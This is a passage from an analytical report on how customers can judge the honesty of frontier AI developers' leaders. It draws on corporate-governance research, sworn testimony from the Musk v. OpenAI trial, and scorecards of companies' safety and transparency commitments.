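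Taylor found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost stockholders at least $200 million. Most of that figure reflects entrenchment, meaning that directors find a dismissal unpleasant or are too close to the chief executive. Only the rest is a real cost to stockholders. Taylor estimated that stockholders' wealth would rise by 3% if directors' reluctance to dismiss chief executives disappeared.

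The 2% figure is probably too low, because boards often let a failing chief executive "retire". *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) ignored the official reasons for departures and estimated that 38% to 55% would not have happened if the company had done well. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2012) found that 15.8% of chief executives at large American companies left each year between 1992 and 2007, including departures through takeovers and bankruptcies. Multiplying the two suggests that 6% to 9% of chief executives lose their jobs each year because of poor performance. This is only a rough figure because the samples differ, but boards seem more willing to remove chief executives than the count of open dismissals suggests.

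All of these studies concern poor financial performance, which directors can see in the accounts. If a chief executive misleads the board while revenue is rising fast, directors won't see that in the accounts. OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled in the year its directors dismissed its chief executive, and few ordinary boards would have considered dismissing anyone after such growth.

Taylor's explanation doesn't transfer well either. In his model, what keeps directors from dismissing a chief executive is mostly their own reluctance, so braver directors would solve the problem. OpenAI's directors were willing to dismiss theirs, but then found that doing so could do real damage because the staff could leave.

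Boards do better when they gather their own impressions. *Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2013) uses unusually detailed records of what directors knew at companies owned by private equity funds. "Soft" information, such as a judgement of the chief executive's competence, influenced decisions much more than financial figures, and it helped directors avoid dismissing people for bad luck. Those directors had a strong financial reason to pay attention and worked closely with the companies. A part-time member of a safety committee would need similar access to staff to form a judgement worth acting on.

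### Whether independent directors change anything

There is only weak evidence that independent directors improve a company's results, though they seem an obvious remedy for entrenchment. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) compared large American companies over several years and found that those with more independent boards did no better. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no sign that this helped them recover.

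A comparison like this can't easily separate cause from effect, since companies choose their own boards. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) used a rule change instead. In 2003 the American stock exchanges began to require independent boards and nominating committees. Some companies already complied, so they could be compared with those that had to change. The companies that had to change became more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor performance.

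One study found that an independent nominating committee mattered even when the board was already independent, and mattered more when the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee under an exemption. The Trust elects its four directors without the committee's permission, which limits the potential harm, but the study is still a reason to take the exemption seriously.

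So independence appears to make boards stricter without making companies noticeably more successful. One reason may be that chief executives tell strict boards less, an argument Adams and Ferreira make in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). Directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. If he tells them more, they give better advice, but they also learn enough to overrule him. More independent directors are more likely to use the information against his wishes, so he tells them less. Stockholders can therefore be better off with a somewhat friendly board that is well informed than with a strict one.

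A chief executive who has just seen a worrying safety test result may bring it to the board the same week if he expects sympathetic directors to help him find a fix. If he expects the directors to cancel the launch, he may ask his staff to run the test again first. The theory that executives share more with sympathetic directors offers some defence of OpenAI's overlapping boards and of the founders' seats at Anthropic, both of which keep directors close to the business. It also fits Duchin and his colleagues' finding that outside directors helped only where information about the company was easy to get.

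The bargain works only if the chief executive wants advice. A committee whose main power is to block a release has little to offer him in return for bad news, even if it is friendly. It needs information that reaches it whether or not he wants to share it, such as the quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports that California now requires. Friendliness also doesn't protect a board from a chief executive who is deliberately deceiving it, because he will tell it whatever keeps it friendly.

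### How much fraud stays hidden, and who finds it

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. They reasoned that Andersen's former clients suddenly faced closer scrutiny from new auditors, investors and journalists. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them was fraud that normal scrutiny would have missed.

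Suppose ten in every hundred companies are committing fraud, both among Andersen's former clients and elsewhere. If the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposes all ten, and normal scrutiny elsewhere exposes three or four, then normal scrutiny catches about a third of the companies committing fraud. If the closer scrutiny missed some cases, normal scrutiny catches less than that.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. It also estimates that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

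Customers can use these figures to see why a clean record is weak evidence of honesty. If the chance that a company is committing fraud starts at 10%, and a third of frauds come to light, then learning that nobody has exposed the company lowers that chance only to about 7%.

The estimate is about misleading investors in listed companies and is based mostly on data from more than twenty years ago, so neither number gives the chance that a particular developer's leaders are lying. False claims about safety tests could be more or less common, but they are probably harder to detect, because company accounts have to follow shared rules and pass an annual audit, and most safety tests don't.

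Even financial fraud is not exposed mainly by boards and auditors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) identifies who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases brought to light by someone other than the company's leadership, employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

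In 82% of the cases where an employee who exposed fraud was publicly named, the employee was fired, resigned under pressure or had their job significantly changed. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In healthcare, where whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

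Employees at a frontier developer are well placed to notice a false claim about a safety test, and some of them care a great deal about safety. They may also hold stock worth millions that would lose value in a scandal. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation but doesn't offer them a reward, so an engineer who reports a falsified test could lose money as well as her job.

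## What insiders, investigators and witnesses have said about leaders

Customers can test a model themselves, but they have to rely on other people's accounts to judge the character of the executives who sell it. Colleagues, directors and investigators have said a great deal about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and much less about the leaders of other frontier developers. Much of the difference comes from lawsuits, especially Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, in which Altman's former colleagues had to answer questions under oath.

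### How to weigh a witness

Courts have long experience of people who contradict each other, and a customer can borrow the questions that lawyers ask:

- Did the witness swear to it? Lying under oath is a crime, though prosecutors rarely charge anyone for lies in civil cases. The bigger advantage may be that the other side's lawyers can question her.
- Did somebody record it at the time? People remember events differently once they know how things turned out.
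- Did the witness see or hear it herself, or is she passing on what a colleague told her?
- Does the statement help or hurt the witness? A person who admits something embarrassing or expensive is usually easier to believe.
- Do documents support it, preferably ones that the witness didn't write or choose?

A statement can do badly on all five and still be true. Rivals with an obvious grudge are sometimes right.

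### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and in Greg Brockman, its president.

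According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to customers. They had acted within their broad discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had also moved hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

People on both sides have quoted these findings, but the summary doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' announcement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, accurately described their reasons for firing him. They may still have been wrong about him. Conduct that doesn't require dismissal might be blameless, or it might involve dishonesty that a board could choose to forgive.

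The part about statements to customers likewise means only that the directors didn't dismiss Altman over anything OpenAI had told its customers. The summary doesn't say that the lawyers checked those statements and found them accurate.

OpenAI has never published a full report, and critics have questioned whether WilmerHale wrote one. OODA Loop (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report, but OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings to the committee. Keeping such a report private can be justified, for example to protect employees who spoke in confidence, but outsiders can't tell which complaints the lawyers investigated or what they concluded about each one, and the summary came from OpenAI, the lawyers' client.

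### Sutskever's memo

Before Altman's dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about him. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about it under oath at a pretrial deposition in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that, on the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which may be why other accounts give a total of about seventy pages.

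The memo is useful because Sutskever wrote it in 2023, before Musk's lawsuit, and filled it with screenshots of messages. But he had witnessed only some of what it described. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through it with him page by page, he said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

In one passage of the memo, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has disputed that the firm fired Altman. Sutskever also included a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer without checking it with Brockman. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to several people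 named in the memo, Sutskever answered that it hadn't occurred to him.

He did suggest in the memo that the directors talk to some of these people, but he didn't know whether they had. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he said no new facts had changed his view.

Sutskever had witnessed at least one episode himself. He said Altman told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded this as lying. A manager who hadn't made up his mind and told each person what they hoped to hear could do the same without necessarily being a liar, though staff couldn't rely on him either.

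Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so he might gain if OpenAI suffered. But he still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These financial ties make his testimony more credible than a rival's would normally be.

In November 2023, he changed sides and signed the staff's letter supporting Altman. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), he told the jury that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He could have signed for that reason without changing his mind about Altman's honesty.

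### The New Yorker investigation

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before Musk's case came to trial, The New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz about whether people could trust Altman. It drew on Sutskever's memos and, according to Tech Brew, on more than 200 pages of notes Dario Amodei made while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

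Amodei's notes are probably the most valuable addition. He left OpenAI in 2020, so he wrote them before he had a competing company to promote. But someone who keeps 200 pages of notes at work may already distrust his colleagues, and is likely to write down what confirms his suspicions. Amodei also now has a large commercial interest in how people read the notes.

Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) gives Altman credit for numerous interviews with the reporters. This shows some openness, since an executive who expects a hostile article can easily decline, but it doesn't establish which side was right about any particular episode.

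### What Altman's critics told the jury

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified by video that the board had no single reason for doing so, and described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley, another of those directors, said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also said the board was hearing about a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Unlike her account of her own doubts, which is first-hand, this claim rests mostly on what staff had told her.

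Murati gave the most specific evidence. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

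Some of the other witnesses said less about honesty than the headlines suggested. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on preparing for very capable AI, described how the company had become more commercial and dissolved her team. Her account is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't by itself show dishonesty, because a leader can change priorities openly.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits. He said that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. But Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that Altman did this. Schizer did not know whether it happened, so his opinion is not evidence that it did. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case.

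During cross-examination, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, DW reported. They were not seven independent sources, because much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and the directors had read the memo before they voted. The New Yorker's article also used the memo, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

The seven drew on more than one source. Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman directly as directors, and Amodei's notes describe an earlier period. An outsider could reasonably treat the seven as perhaps three or four partly separate accounts, which is still more than most chief executives face.

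### What Altman and his supporters said

Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the witnesses who had described him otherwise. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). No other answer would have been believable, because nobody can truthfully claim never to have lied, though Molo presumably hoped the jury would hear a confession.

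Altman rejected the accusation that he had stolen a charity. He argued that OpenAI needed a for-profit business to raise enough money, and that its work had created an extremely large charity. He said the founders had resisted Musk because they didn't think any one person should control AI more capable than humans. He also said the founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

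Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, testified that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard and that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and its mission. He also said that when he told Musk at a 2018 staff meeting that racing to build very capable AI would be unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. According to Piedmont Exedra, colleagues later gave him a trophy with a golden jackass on it and an inscription urging him never to stop being "a jackass for safety". On cross-examination he agreed that his stake in OpenAI had been worth more than $10 million.

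OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was jealous and wanted to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI. Many of Altman's other critics also compete with him. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever has his own company. Eddy also raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy in the deposition. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

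Sutskever also recalled that OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic on the weekend after the dismissal, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He didn't know which side had proposed it. The talks ended almost at once, and he said Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

These connections are a reason for caution, but a customer who ignored everyone with a conflict of interest would have almost no one left to listen to. The people who know a chief executive best are their senior colleagues, who in AI own stock if they stay and often start or join a competitor if they leave.

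The jury and judge in Musk's case against OpenAI did not rule on whether Altman had been honest. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

### Two statements compared

Murati's account of the safety review is the most damaging specific claim, and Achiam's praise is among the warmest sworn testimony in Altman's favour. The answers to the five questions are quite different for these two statements.

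| | Murati on the safety review | Achiam on OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn? | Yes, in a recorded deposition. | Yes, in front of the jury. |
| Recorded at the time? | Partly. Sutskever's memo described the episode in 2023. | No. He gave a general impression of more than eight years. |
| First-hand? | Yes. She spoke to both Altman and Kwon. | Yes about his own work, but not about what Altman told the directors. |
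| Against the witness's interest? | No. She runs a competing company. | No. His stake was worth more than $10 million. |
| Supported by documents? | Partly. The memo includes screenshots, but she supplied them. | The trophy supports his story about Musk, but not his opinion of Altman. |

Murati's interest in the matter weakens her account less than it may seem. She was complaining about this episode in 2023, when she was still a senior executive at OpenAI and had good reason to want the company to succeed. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she also supported Altman's return that November because she feared the company would fall apart. Her support makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy who wanted him gone whatever the consequences.

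The evidence is weakest on what Altman was thinking. If he told Murati one thing and Kwon told her another, Altman may have lied, he may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have been unclear. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying about this episode, but admitted at his deposition that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. An outsider can be fairly confident that Altman gave Murati an inaccurate account of the lawyers' view, but should be much less confident that he knew it was inaccurate. Kwon's messages from that week would be better evidence than anything Murati or Sutskever could add now.

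Achiam's testimony shows that a senior employee who cares about safety, and who was willing to argue with Musk in front of the whole staff, thinks well of Altman and Brockman. A dishonest leader might find it hard to keep such a person's respect for eight years. But Achiam may never have been able to see whether Altman told directors the truth, and the jury was not deciding whether Altman worked hard.

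The comparison is slightly unfair to Altman, because people are less likely to record honesty than dishonesty. The best evidence in his favour would be a written record of him telling directors or customers something true that hurt him.

### When employees can speak

Until May 2024, outsiders could learn very little from the silence of former OpenAI employees. That month Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose stock that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

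Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned stock, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. The signature proves that he approved the documents but not that he read every clause, since executives often sign papers that their lawyers prepare. OpenAI apologised, told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and removed them from its standard departure papers.

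In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's case to hear their view that OpenAI was abandoning its mission, according to Sina's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026). One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then joined Anthropic, stated that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the non-disparagement terms. His claim contradicts Altman's public statement, and the signed documents are consistent with either account.

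Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as one of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company had stopped using them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He acknowledged this after outsiders had begun asking about the agreements, so Anthropic earns some credit for candour, but less than if it had disclosed the clauses first.

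The changes at both companies improved the evidence available to customers, but former employees are still not neutral. Many still own stock, and they must still keep confidential information about their former employer's technology and business private.

A published whistleblowing policy lets employees see where to take a concern and what protection the company promises, and lets outsiders later compare that promise with what happened. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review and published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found in mid-2025 that no other large developer had published its full policy. California's law now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, but a company can comply without showing customers how the channel works.

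Some employees have voiced concerns when they resigned. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. People who give up a well-paid job usually mean what they say, so their statements are good evidence of sincere disagreement. But they seldom accuse a named executive of a specific lie, and it would be a mistake for customers to read that accusation into their statements.

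### Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Hassabis

The trial in Oakland examined Musk's honesty as well as Altman's. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply to his claims, that he had accepted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he thought he could control it. OpenAI's lawyer showed him emails he wrote before OpenAI was founded, discussing whether a standard for-profit company would be better. Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me", according to PBS. The emails are good evidence because he wrote them years before he had any reason to prepare for a trial. However, considering a for-profit company in 2015 doesn't prove that he was insincere about the nonprofit he went on to fund.

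Musk also said it was "partly" true that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to a CNBC report in Slashdot's *Musk Concludes Testimony At OpenAI Trial*. This admission is probably credible, because it hurt him and he gained nothing by making it.

In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Elon Musk of misleading investors by announcing that he had secured the funding to take his car company, Tesla, private. He paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman without admitting or denying the charge. In 2023 a jury found him not liable in a shareholder lawsuit over the same announcement.

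Mark Zuckerberg has a long regulatory record at Meta. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their control over personal data. The settlement requires Zuckerberg to certify personally every quarter that Meta is complying with its privacy programme, and he can face penalties if he certifies falsely. Few chief executives have to make such certifications, and a hospital might want them from the head of its own supplier.

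Authors sued Meta for training AI models on pirated books. According to an internal message in the case, staff had permission to use a pirate library called LibGen after raising the matter with "MZ". Zuckerberg said under oath in his deposition that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. He may have approved a general recommendation without learning the library's name, or employees may have written "MZ" when people around him made the decision.

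There is less testimony about Dario Amodei. Sutskever said that Amodei, while at OpenAI, had wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair, but added that he didn't know exactly what they were. His account suggests ambition, which is not the same as dishonesty. In a separate suit by authors, a federal judge found in 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The case concerned copyright law and is weak evidence of whether Amodei tells customers the truth, though a customer may think worse of the company for it.

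One of the more relevant official findings about Demis Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, came in 2017, when Britain's data regulator ruled that London's Royal Free hospital trust had broken data-protection law when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test a kidney-injury app. The ruling was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the data. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and its rules on patient data were. That suggests carelessness at the time, but no regulator accused Hassabis, who runs the company, of lying about it.

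The number of accusations against these leaders is a poor basis for ranking them. Suppose two chief executives each mislead five colleagues, and one of them then quarrels with a billionaire who can pay lawyers for years. The lawyers obtain his messages and question the five colleagues under oath, and newspapers print the results. The other chief executive's colleagues never have to testify, so an outsider counts five accusations against the first and none against the second.

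Altman's position is much like the first executive's. Without Musk's suit, nobody would have questioned Sutskever about where his screenshots came from, or recorded Murati's answer about the safety review. The suit also helped Altman, because his lawyers could show how much of the memo was second-hand. No opponent has had the same chance to look through Amodei's and Hassabis's messages, though they may have nothing comparable to hide.

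## The record of promises and disclosures

A customer can check whether a developer kept a public promise by comparing it with what the company did next. The promise is usually on the company's website, often with a date, and the company's later actions are often public too. This evidence has gaps, but it exists for every large developer, including those whose executives have never had to testify in a lawsuit.

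### Which promises a customer can test

The method is to record a developer's promises and compare them with what it did. Suppose the hospital group gives one employee a week to check a developer's record before buying an AI assistant. She copies each promise word for word, notes its date and who made it, and saves the page in case the company rewrites it. Then she looks for evidence of what the company had done by its own deadline.

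If the company has changed a promise, she has to check when. A company that announces in March that it can't meet a June deadline has changed its mind openly. If it lets the deadline pass and edits the page in July, it has broken its word and made matters worse by editing the page. The hospital may dislike both outcomes equally, but it can learn much more about the company's honesty from the quiet edit.

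Many promises are too vague to test. The L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counted 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus. That purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and Anthropic warned investors that it might not achieve it. It is hard to think of anything the company could do next year that would clearly break such a promise.

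The column compared it with "Don't be evil", the motto of Google's founders, which no regulator could have enforced. In 2012, however, the Federal Trade Commission had a case against Google because the company had made a specific statement to users of Apple's Safari browser. Google had told them that the browser's default settings would prevent it from tracking them, and the commission accused it of tracking them anyway. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

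### What the scorecards measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government, most of them in 2023. It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. For each company, two researchers separately searched what it had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point for each item they found enough evidence for. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

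The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%.

A missing point doesn't show that a company broke its word. It shows that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept it, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. Eleven companies scored nothing for protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the individual scores.)

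Points can also overstate what a company has done. The companies did best on a promise to label AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, largely because those that made neither got full marks automatically. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was undermining those steps in other ways. Meta, for example, got its point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

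*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured openness rather than promise-keeping. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Much of that fall could come from changes in the scoring, because the researchers made several items stricter and left only nine unchanged.

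Companies have become less willing to report to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. According to the official summary of the 2025 edition, 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public documents. Anthropic still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta.

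The hospital would learn more from individual items than from the totals. Anthropic scored on all but two of the items where OpenAI did. One of the two was disclosing its policy on keeping and deleting users' data, which may matter more than the other 99 items to a buyer worried about patient notes. The researchers scored these disclosures in 2025, so the hospital should check whether they have changed.

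For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies. They used public documents and survey answers from five of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, but the experts graded each area as a whole and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades, and no company got more than a C+.

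The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. This is a limitation when judging safety practices and a much bigger one when judging honesty, because a company could get a good grade by convincingly describing tests it never ran.

One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. An executive who sincerely opposes the ban and openly explains why does worse on this indicator than one who signs without meaning it.

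The table gives the results for five frontier developers.

| | White House commitments (evidence to the end of 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 out of 100 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 41 out of 100 | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | 31 out of 100 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 out of 100 | C |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 out of 100 | F |

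The results broadly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both academic studies, and all three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautioned buyers that the institute's scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

### A report card from campaigners

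Campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card* in autumn 2026, a year after OpenAI signed its memorandum with California's attorney general. They had already complained to him about the company's board, and their grades reflect their advocacy.

The memorandum gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the commercial company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, so the hospital's employee would record that it kept this promise. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. They may well be right that two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are too few, but that is mainly an objection to the terms the attorney general accepted. It is weak evidence that OpenAI's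 leaders acted in bad faith.

The campaigners, like Not For Private Gain, also question whether the Safety and Security Committee has enough staff. This complaint is more serious because the memorandum requires the Foundation to provide the staff, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the committee has enough.

The accusation of self-dealing needs the same caution. One example is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Owning part of a supplier creates a conflict of interest, but whether anyone abused it depends on what the other directors knew and whether the three men stayed out of the decision.

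The report card is most useful as a reading list, because it links to many of the documents behind its claims. A customer can read those documents without accepting the grades.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

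By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Once the team no longer existed, it became hard to accept that OpenAI had planned to give it little computing power at first and much more later. Such a plan was possible, since the four years had barely begun and OpenAI had never published a yearly schedule. OpenAI said other researchers would continue the work, so some computing power presumably still went to it, but the company does not appear to have published how much.

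The employee should probably record this as a promise that OpenAI did not keep, as far as outsiders can tell, and note that the main evidence comes from anonymous sources. She shouldn't record it as a lie, because two of the people behind the promise were about to lead the team and had good reason to want it kept.

The pledge also shows that a promise can be hard to check even when it includes a number. Outsiders didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so they couldn't work out what 20% of it was. If OpenAI had published the total and a yearly schedule, the dispute would have ended quickly.

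### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not provide the safeguards the policy required. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a new version that dropped this promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

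Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals that it described as non-binding.

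The argument has some merit. If a pause by Anthropic merely moved customers and researchers to a less careful company, the world might be no safer. Critics reply that every developer can reason this way. If each company has to pause only when the others do, none has to pause first. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

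Future of Life Institute reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The hospital can record Anthropic's change as an announced revision. The company published the new policy and gave its reasons, which counts in favour of its openness, and the old policy doesn't appear to have required a pause at the time.

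The February 2026 change still matters for judging how far customers can rely on Anthropic's promises. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made this one. An earlier version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk. Customers who had read that provision had some warning that competition could weaken the company's commitments.

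Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for a few weeks that summer, which shows it was willing to accept some delay without the old promise, though an open-ended halt would have been a much larger sacrifice. Thezvi reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too.

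Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of an industry-wide slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support one. The institute objected that these proposals depend on companies in several countries stopping together, and that nobody has defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. The hospital should not yet give the three companies credit for keeping this promise, because as it stands none of them could break it.

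### Safety reports that came late

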